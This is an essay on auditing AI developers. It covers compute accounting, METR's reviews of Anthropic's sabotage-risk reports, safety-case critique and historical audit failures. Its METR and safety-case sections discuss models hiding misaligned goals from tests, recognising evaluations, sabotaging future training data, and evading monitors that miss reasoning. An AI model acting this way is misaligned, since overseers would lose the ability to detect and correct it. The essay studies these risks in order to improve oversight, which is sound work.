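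Deciding what counts as safety work takes judgment. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer but also easier to sell. A developer could meet a target of using 20% of its compute for safety by relabeling work it would have done anyway. The auditor can make this harder by having the developer define safety work before the period starts, and by reporting the safety total with and without the doubtful cases.

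### Nuclear safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets countries use nuclear power but requires most of them to forgo nuclear weapons. The IAEA checks those countries' accounts of their nuclear material to verify that none is diverted to weapons. Shavit saw this as a precedent for monitoring AI compute, because the same centrifuges can produce fuel for reactors or uranium for bombs.

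The basic method is material balance accounting. For each part of a plant, inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

An AI developer's compute accounts can miss a forbidden training run, because a small percentage of a very large total can be enough for one. Nuclear material accounts have the same weakness. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 517 kg, 3 kg is missing, and inspectors ask whether measurement error could explain the gap. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as the approximate amount at which it can't exclude the possibility of a bomb. A plant that handled 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1% could lose 80 kg, ten times that amount, without the accounts showing it.

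Accurate accounts of declared material can miss undeclared work, as happened in Iraq. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the country's declared nuclear material in the 1980s and reported no diversion. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the same site the IAEA had been visiting.

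The IAEA then began to look for undeclared activity as well as checking declared material. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement. Countries that join have to report more of their nuclear work, including some research and equipment manufacturing. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles of highly enriched uranium can reveal what a building was used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists satellite images and remote surveillance among the agency's other tools.

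Proposals for AI seem to repeat the earlier emphasis on declared material. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones. They consider finding hidden chips the weakest point of any such system. One of the eight, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors continuously check declared data centers and re-run some of their work. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while two others set the limit a thousand times higher. A lower limit would require inspectors to find smaller sites.

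In some ways, chips are easier to control than nuclear material. Inspectors can count them exactly, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

But unlike plutonium, compute leaves nothing that inspectors can weigh or sample after it is used, so they depend on records made at the time to find out what a chip calculated. A developer can also copy a model's weights without changing the original, so inspectors can't detect the copy by checking for missing stock, as they can with stolen plutonium. Any fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb is fairly stable. Cankaya and colleagues also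 point out that compute has many more legitimate uses than nuclear material.

An AI auditor usually has less power than an IAEA inspector. An auditor hired by a developer can visit the sites the contract covers, but may need a government's help to look for sites the developer hasn't mentioned.

### Compute and danger

The EU uses its compute threshold as a rough guide to what a model can do, not as proof that the model is dangerous. A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model's abilities don't present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

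People can also do serious harm with a small amount of compute. Retraining an existing model to help criminals takes far less compute than building it did, and would probably go unnoticed within the 3% of chip-hours that nobody can explain. Shavit accepts that a system for monitoring large training runs can't prevent harmful uses of small ones.

Training transcripts reveal more than chip-hours do, because they include the training data. An auditor could use one to check whether a developer trained its model on hacking software, for example. The transcript wouldn't show how well the model had learned to use that software, or whether its safeguards would stop a customer from using it that way. Two developers could each declare a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations and account for every chip-hour, yet one model could be far more dangerous than the other.

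## Claims that rest on judgment

An auditor who had re-run every test, read every log and accounted for every chip would still have to judge whether the model was safe enough. That judgment depends on whether the tests cover the right dangers, whether their results carry over to real use, whether the safeguards are adequate, whether the remaining risk is low, and whether the benefits justify that risk. Facts can rule out some answers to each question, but no record can settle any of them.

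### Where the facts run out

An auditor can establish as fact that the tests omit a danger known from past incidents, criminal methods or other developers' tests. Whether the tests cover the right dangers is still partly a judgment, because nobody can list the dangers that no one has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might notice biological threats that humans miss. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a separate claim, so reviewers can at least challenge it.

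Whether test results carry over to real use depends on how closely the test resembles it. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real attacks aren't drawn from that set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. It gives each query a continuous measure of risk, and the highest risk found grows predictably as the number of queries rises from a test to real use. An evaluator could use this to estimate whether a model will ever explain how to make chlorine gas. The forecast assumes that the test queries resemble those that users will send, but attackers who learn a new trick will send different ones.

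Facts can show that safeguards are inadequate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. If another three weeks of attacks found nothing, that would be reassuring, but the auditor would still have to judge how hard real attackers will try and how many successful attacks are too many.

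A risk rating of "low" can't be checked against facts until "low" is given a number. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death to an individual as broadly acceptable, and one in 10,000 as the most that members of the public should face. These limits don't transfer easily to catastrophes. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everybody gives each person the same risk as 8,000 scattered deaths a year worldwide, but few people would regard the two as equally bad. AI developers mostly describe risk in words. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, while acknowledging that the evidence could plausibly still support "very low".

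The claim that a model's benefits justify its risks depends most on judgment. If a developer argues that its model will speed up medical research, an auditor can check how much time the model saved in past projects and whether a weaker model would have done nearly as well. But no fact determines how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. An auditor can give the facts to whoever has the authority to decide, but shouldn't present "the benefits justify the risk" as an audit finding.

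### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best public record of outsiders judging such claims is probably a series of five reviews that METR published between October 2025 and November 2026. The first covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published METR's review and an internal one alongside the report.

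Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and on whether the company's redactions were appropriate. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule that Claude Opus 4 was below one of the company's danger thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, including that the company hadn't directly trained the model's written reasoning to win human approval.

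Anthropic first answered the checklist by saying that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The amount of pressure was a question of fact, but the judgment that Opus 4 couldn't hide bad intentions depended on it.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and accepted that each of nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models, contributed little risk. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by "instinct", without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could catch. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

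The dissents were more serious in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it was "uncertain" about a central claim, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened those tests. It also said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the model hadn't already been on sale for weeks without a major incident.

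In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the same model posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR found this evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

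Anthropic's next report covered the models it had in July 2026. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR therefore accepted the main conclusion in all four reviews but found fault with the arguments for it. The conclusions may have been right and Anthropic may have argued for them badly, or reviewers may find it easier to criticize a step in an argument than to reject a conclusion that nothing has yet refuted. The agreement alone can't show which explanation is correct.

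METR also has weaker grounds for agreeing than it did in 2025, when it could point to how little Opus 4 could do. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model did too well for the tests to set an upper limit on its ability. METR wrote that it believed the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

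### What another reviewer could check

Some of METR's findings are easy to check. METR found that Anthropic's summary of the staff survey counted one missing answer as a "no", and anyone with the survey responses could confirm this. METR also objected that the Opus 4.6 report never says how much misbehavior would count as evidence of dangerous goals, and anyone can check that by reading the report.

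Other findings depend on private material. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the 2025 checklist and could interview only one employee to check them. It also couldn't verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power Opus 4 had used than earlier models. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR downgraded or dropped some objections after private correspondence with Anthropic. Another reviewer would need to see that correspondence to know whether those changes were justified.

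The difficulty of checking an auditor's judgment from outside was greatest in November 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reviewer with the same files might have reached a different conclusion, and outsiders can't tell how likely that is.

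Anthropic also had the right to veto the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues. The reviewers report that the company made no redactions and that they didn't change any of their conclusions. Readers can tell that a company didn't veto a published review, but they wouldn't learn of a blocked one unless the reviewer was free to say so.

When readers can't check a judgment, they must rely more on the reviewer's independence. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an Anthropic researcher says METR has no financial relationship with the company. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in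 a shared building that hosts some of them. None of this shows that METR softened a finding, and its published dissents are some evidence that it didn't. But the objection has more force for a judgment such as "the risk is low" than for a miscounted survey answer, which is an error no matter who reports it.

### How reviewers attack a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. British regulators require a safety case from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs. In its August 2026 report, for example, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere. It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the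 way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests.

A reviewer can accept evidence but deny that it supports the claim. Anthropic argued that Opus 4's weakness against prompts designed to trick it was a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable.

A reviewer can also look for assumptions the argument needs but doesn't state. The Opus 4.6 report listed conditions under which its conclusion would also apply to later models. METR noticed that the list omitted the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude at a large scale. If one did and had weaker safeguards, a model might get better opportunities for sabotage there.

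Supports that look separate may fail together. Suppose a monitor and a second safeguard each miss 10% of sabotage attempts. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of attempts get past both, but if the same trick defeats both, 10% do. Two of Anthropic's four supports may have this problem. If models can recognize alignment tests, both the latest results and part of earlier models' good record become less reliable.

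The final step of a safety case is to add up the risks. "Contributes little" might be true of each of nine routes to catastrophe and still be misleading about the total. If each route independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%.

The main danger is that authors start from the conclusion and collect support for it, as happened with the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft. A reviewer can test for this by asking which result would have changed the authors' minds. In 2025, METR similarly asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion.

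### Several reviewers working separately

If only one reviewer calls a risk low, readers can't tell whether others would agree. The simplest remedy is to give several reviewers the same evidence, have each write down a conclusion before seeing the others', and publish every conclusion. Suppose five reviewers put the chance that a model will contribute to a major attack within a year at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%. The middle estimate is 0.5% and the average is about 2.6%. A committee could truthfully report either, but readers would learn more from seeing that the estimates differ by a factor of 100. They could then ask the reviewer who said 10% for reasons.

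According to *Lessons Learned*, both reviews of Anthropic's 2025 report agreed with its conclusion but disagreed with some details or framings. METR had received a draft of the internal review early in its own work, so the two opinions were not fully independent. Reviewers who never talk to each other can also share training, friends and assumptions, so whoever selects them should include some who expect to disagree.

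The reviewers should meet after recording their separate conclusions. Some disagreements will disappear because one reviewer misread a test result or knew something the others didn't. The report should include both the first and the final estimates, since reviewers may move toward the most senior person's view rather than the best argument.

### Deciding in advance what would count

People can interpret almost any result as reassuring once they have seen it. A developer and its auditor can limit this by agreeing on a rule beforehand. For example, they might agree that the developer will not release the model without stronger safeguards if it completes more than 30% of a chosen set of tasks, or if two of the five reviewers put the risk above 1%. The 30% threshold is still a judgment, but the people who choose it don't yet know whether it will help or hurt the release.

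The rule also needs to cover inconclusive results, because otherwise the developer will probably treat them as passes. METR's test of Mythos 5, for example, couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. In such a case, the rule might require the developer to assume that the model has the ability until a harder test shows otherwise.

Developers can still change the rule. Between its February and August 2026 risk reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An update can be reasonable, since an old threshold may turn out to be vague or to measure the wrong thing. When a threshold has changed since the last audit, the auditor should judge the model by both versions and report whether the conclusions differ.

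### Weighting experts by their record

When experts disagree, some may be better judges than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for combining their opinions, which he called the classical model, that gives more weight to experts who do better on questions with known answers. Researchers have used it to estimate the risks of nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

Each expert first answers calibration questions whose answers the organizer knows but the expert doesn't. For an AI audit, one question might be how many hours an outside team needed to break an earlier model's safeguards. For each question, the expert gives three numbers: one that the answer has a 5% chance of being below, one that it is equally likely to be above or below, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's uncertainty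 is realistic, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall into them.

The model then calculates

weight = accuracy × information

accuracy = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the share of answers that should fall into bin i, and sᵢ is the share that did. The sum is zero if the shares match and grows as they diverge. χ² is a random variable that follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, so accuracy is roughly the probability that an expert with realistic uncertainty would do at least this badly by chance. Information is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. An expert whose accuracy is below a cutoff gets no weight.

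Suppose three experts answer 20 questions and the cutoff is 0.05:

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Accuracy | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 84% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 16% |
| C | 5, 5, 6, 4 | 0.001 | 2.5 | 0% |

Nine of the 20 true answers fell outside C's ranges, when only about two should have, although C gave the narrowest ranges and might sound the most authoritative. Suppose the auditor then asks about something unknown, such as the number of serious AI-assisted attacks next year. A's answer implies a 2% chance of more than ten attacks, and B's implies a 20% chance. The weighted estimate is 0.84 × 2% + 0.16 × 20%, or about 5%. Equal weights for A and B would give 11%.

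The evidence for the method is fairly good but not overwhelming. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions in each of 33 studies and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies on a measure that combined accuracy with information. Equal weighting was more accurate on the new questions, but performance weighting gave about twice as much information. Cooke was testing his own method, and the test covered only questions with known answers, so it can't show how well the weights work for the questions that matter most.

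An AI auditor may struggle to find 20 good calibration questions. Questions about old benchmark scores are easy to write, but an expert who has memorized the scores will look better than one who understands attackers.

### Predictions that events can score

Auditors can also test their own judgment by making dated predictions. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about how its models would perform. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, it still found relatively few predictions that could turn out to be false.

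A good prediction names an event, a deadline, a probability and the person who will decide whether the event happened. Suppose an auditor makes three in January:

- 90% that an outside team will get past the model's safeguards by 30 June. It does.
- 20% that the developer will report a critical safety incident by 31 December. It doesn't.
- 70% that the developer's next model will complete over half of a held-out set of hacking tasks. It completes a third.

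The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it didn't:

[(0.9 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.7 − 0)²] ÷ 3 = (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49) ÷ 3 = 0.18

A score of zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% will score 0.25. Nearly all of this auditor's penalty comes from the third forecast. Three forecasts are far too few to measure skill, but a firm that makes 50 a year would soon have a record that its customers could compare with other firms'.

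The score also gives auditors a reason to report their probabilities honestly. An auditor who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. This assumes the auditor can't influence the outcome. An auditor who predicts nobody will find a serious flaw has a reason not to look hard for one, so someone else should do the search.

### Catastrophes give almost nothing to score

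These methods are least useful for rare catastrophes, where auditors most need them. Suppose one auditor puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 1%. If no catastrophe occurs that year, their Brier scores differ by only about 0.0001. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe for the record to favor the first auditor by 20 to 1. Counting ten similar developers separately would reduce that to 33 years, but the models would have changed many times by then.

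Auditors could instead score predictions about smaller events, such as minor break-ins or the abilities of the next model, but skill at these may not carry over to larger ones. A forecaster can learn from hundreds of ordinary cyberattacks and still be wrong about the first one that a model plans and carries out itself. Barnett and Thiergart note that forecasters of AI abilities have no established track record, and that there may be few generations of models left to build one on before models become dangerous. Small incidents may also be a poor guide to large ones if a capable model behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage.

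This is a strong objection to treating a good score as proof that an auditor is right about catastrophes, but a much weaker one to recording judgments, because people can later find specific mistakes in an explicit judgment. Anthropic's statement that training had put negligible pressure on its model's reasoning was on the checklist, so METR could question it and the company could correct it. If the company had written only that it had "considered the relevant factors", there would have been no specific claim to question or correct.

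An auditor who judges a risk to be low should also write down what would probably happen first if that judgment were wrong. For example, outside teams might catch the model hiding its mistakes, or monitors might find sabotage attempts in the company's logs. If either happens, readers will know which part of the judgment failed, and the auditor will have to revise the judgment or explain publicly why it still stands.

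## Audits that became rituals

Auditors struggle with a claim like "low risk" because no record can settle it, but auditors in other fields have also failed on questions as simple as whether a fire exit was locked. They usually had a procedure, followed at least some of it and signed a report. Sociologists and accounting scholars were trying to explain such failures decades before anyone audited an AI company.

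### Power's argument

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known explanation in the pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and the book *The Audit Society* (1997). He observed that since the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America had spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching, environmental management and much else. He traced this growth to political demands for accountability.

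Power argued that audits spread because they comfort people. A minister who can't judge whether a hospital treats its patients well can read that auditors found its procedures satisfactory, and stop worrying. Since outsiders rarely know how much an auditor checked before giving an opinion, a careless audit can reassure them as much as a careful one until something goes wrong. The usual response then is to order more audits.

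He also argued that auditors increasingly check an organization's systems of control instead of what those systems are supposed to control. At the hospital, they might check that managers review complaints every month, but not whether patients recover. This is reasonable, because auditors can't examine every patient or payment, but a system can run exactly as designed while the results are terrible. An AI auditor could confirm that a developer's safety committee meets monthly and keeps minutes without learning whether it has ever delayed a model.

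Finally, organizations change to make themselves auditable. Some set up an office to deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, which Power called decoupling. In others, staff begin to work toward whatever the auditors check, which he called colonization. A university department might publish more papers and neglect its teaching because assessors can count papers.

### Meyer and Rowan on formal structure

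The idea of decoupling came from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that organizations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because outsiders expect them. A company with a safety department looks responsible, which helps it win contracts whether or not the department makes anything safer.

Procedures that please outsiders often get in the way of the work, so organizations keep the two apart. Managers avoid inspecting the work too closely, because that would expose the gap between the procedures and what people actually do, and everyone assumes in good faith that everyone else is doing their job. Schools, one of Meyer and Rowan's main examples, carefully control who may teach and which courses students take, but rarely check what happens in the classroom.

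An organization's written procedures can become separated from its actual work without anyone lying, so an auditor who looks only for dishonest staff will miss the problem. The auditor has to compare the written procedure with a sample of the work. Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling and treated inspection as a threat to it. Power added, more pessimistically, that inspection can itself become one of the procedures an organization keeps apart from its work.

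### Objections to Power

Power offers few measurements. In *The Audit Society — Second Thoughts* (2000), he accepted that many of his claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers had yet to show that the audit explosion extended beyond Britain. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he also took up criticisms about how the effects he described persist and change. He answered with a later model of how the audit trail, the records organizations keep so that others can check their work, shapes those organizations.

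The idea spread despite the lack of measurement. Josephine Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society*, a critical reading of Power, opens by acknowledging his extraordinary success for an academic writing about audit. The political scientist Vernon Bogdanor, reviewing Power's book in *In checking, we trust*, called its conclusion "difficult to quarrel with". That could also be a weakness, because almost any result fits the theory if an audit that changes nothing counts as decoupling and one that changes a lot counts as colonization.

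Power also doesn't compare audited organizations with similar unaudited ones, so his work can't show what share of audits are rituals, or whether a shallow audit is still better than none. It is more useful for suggesting questions to ask about a particular audit. In each of the following cases, the main question is at what point the checkers stopped comparing claims with the facts.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

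Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, a few weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600 million. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved its accounts every year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

A committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, published an investigation in February 2002. Much of it concerned four companies, known as the Raptors, which Enron had set up to cover its losses if certain investments fell in value. The Raptors' main asset was Enron's own stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. When its investments and its share price fell together, the Raptors couldn't pay. The committee found that the Raptors had allowed Enron to overstate its earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters.

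Andersen knew how the Raptors worked. It had billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on such deals, on top of its audit fees. By the end of 2000, two of the four Raptors couldn't cover what they owed. Enron's accountants, working with Andersen, decided to count the other two's spare funds toward the shortfall, so Enron didn't have to report a loss.

Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that advised its auditors on difficult questions, disagreed with several of Enron's accounting treatments. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. A month earlier, senior partners had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. According to an internal email about the meeting, they thought that fees could reach $100 million a year.

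Andersen therefore had much of the evidence it needed, though Enron hid some facts about other deals. Andersen drew the wrong conclusion from that evidence when it accepted an accounting treatment that its own specialist would have rejected. Better access to evidence would not have fixed that. After the scandal, Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling them many kinds of consulting.

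### Two factory disasters

In August 2012 the Italian firm RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a nonprofit's standard for working conditions. RINA relied on a local subcontractor's inspection. A few weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) points out that locked emergency exits and barred windows, both clear violations of the standard, trapped some of them. A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, but that doesn't explain why people couldn't get out.

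An inspector can check an exit by pushing the door. Either nobody did, or the doors were unlocked during the inspection and locked afterward. If they were unlocked, the inspector's observation was correct but didn't show whether workers could get out on an ordinary working day. The barred windows are harder to explain this way, because managers can't easily take bars off for a visit and put them back. More likely, an inspector saw the bars, or could have, and the factory got its certificate anyway.

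Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka in Bangladesh that housed several clothing factories, collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. At least two of the factories had undergone audits under a retailers' program, the Business Social Compliance Initiative. These audits covered working conditions but not the strength of the building, which was left to the local authorities, so an auditor could have reported correctly on wages, working hours and first-aid supplies without detecting that the building was unsafe.

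The day before the collapse, an engineer did check whether the building was safe. The engineer looked at its cracks and said it was unsafe, but had no power to close it. A bank on a lower floor kept its staff away, while the factories' managers ordered their workers back in.

### What affects the violations that auditors report

These disasters are extreme cases, so they can't show how factory audits usually go wrong. Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory with each other, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, couldn't explain the results. The average audit reported about 6.5 violations.

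| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| A member of the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all female, compared with all male | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, compared with all male | 7% more |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

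Teams with more experience also reported more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no significant difference, so training in tasks such as detecting false payroll records seems to matter more than general education.

Most of these effects are modest. When the factory paid for the audit, the average number of reported violations fell from 6.5 to 5.9. But several effects can occur together. If they multiply, as the study's model assumes, an all-male team that was paid by the factory and included a returning auditor would report about 17% fewer violations than a mixed-gender team of newcomers paid by the buyer.

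The effect of who pays may be larger in other industries. In this study, the buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit, and usually who would pay, so an auditor who was lenient to please a factory risked annoying the buyer. An AI developer that chooses its auditor, sets the scope and pays the bill has much more influence than those factories had.

Unannounced visits made surprisingly little difference, given that announced ones gave factories several weeks to prepare. But a count of violations may hide the benefit. The auditors recorded a locked exit and inadequate first-aid supplies as one violation each, so on an unannounced visit auditors could find more locked exits and fewer minor faults but report the same total.

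The study also has no ground truth, because Short and colleagues knew how many violations the auditors reported but not how many existed. Auditors reported 2.8 fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. The factory may have fixed its problems or learned what to hide, and the counts can't show which. The auditing company also didn't assign auditors at random. It said it chose them mainly by language and availability, which makes bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

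### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an old patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe that, by design, had been close to the fuel system for decades.

The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have caught the danger. He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this assumption.

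BAE handed over its work with more than 40% of the hazards still "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that BAE did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, then supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports. Each organization could assume that another had checked the details, much as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

The safety case went wrong even earlier, when it rated a fuel leak as "improbable", meaning that one might happen to one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet. The air force's board of inquiry later found an average of about 40 fuel leaks a year in the maintenance records. The air force already had these records, so checking the rating required no new test.

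A record of safe use is evidence, and METR gave it some weight in its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report. But the Nimrod's record covered accidents and left out the fuel leaks, which were an earlier warning. An auditor who is told that an AI model has caused no disaster should ask for records of its smaller failures, like those in an aircraft's maintenance log.

### New York City's hiring-software law

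New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest of these cases to an AI safety audit. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary and tell applicants that the tool is in use. The audit must compare how often the tool favors applicants of different sexes and races.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. They couldn't tell whether the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each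 employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders can't see how it decided. *Null Compliance* is named after this situation, in which a missing audit isn't evidence of a violation.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish bad results. Those results could help people suing for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If employers with bad results don't post them, the published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is.

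Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. The main figure in each is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

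Some of the figures weren't based on real applicants. When an employer doesn't have enough data, the auditor may use "test data", and 16% of the audit reports did. In some cases, the auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 however biased the software is.

The audits based on real data had other problems. Auditors may pool data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose 50 more people had applied in the example above without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool selected all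 50 women instead, the ratio would be 1.2.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that reported how many applicants had missing data, and found that the true values of 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They consider it unlikely that all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the figure was 28%. That is still too high to treat the published ratios as proof of fairness. Yet one auditor described tools as having "passed" even when data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

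The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to enforce the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

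The comptroller back-checked the department's work using only public documents. If all 17 problems were real, the department had caught about 6% of them. The department's staff hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so they seem to have missed problems more from a lack of effort and skill than from a lack of access.

Local Law 144 may not stay a ritual. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects the department to toughen its enforcement generally under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. But better enforcement will do little about employers who decide the law doesn't cover them unless the city also checks those decisions.

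### Allegations about security certificates

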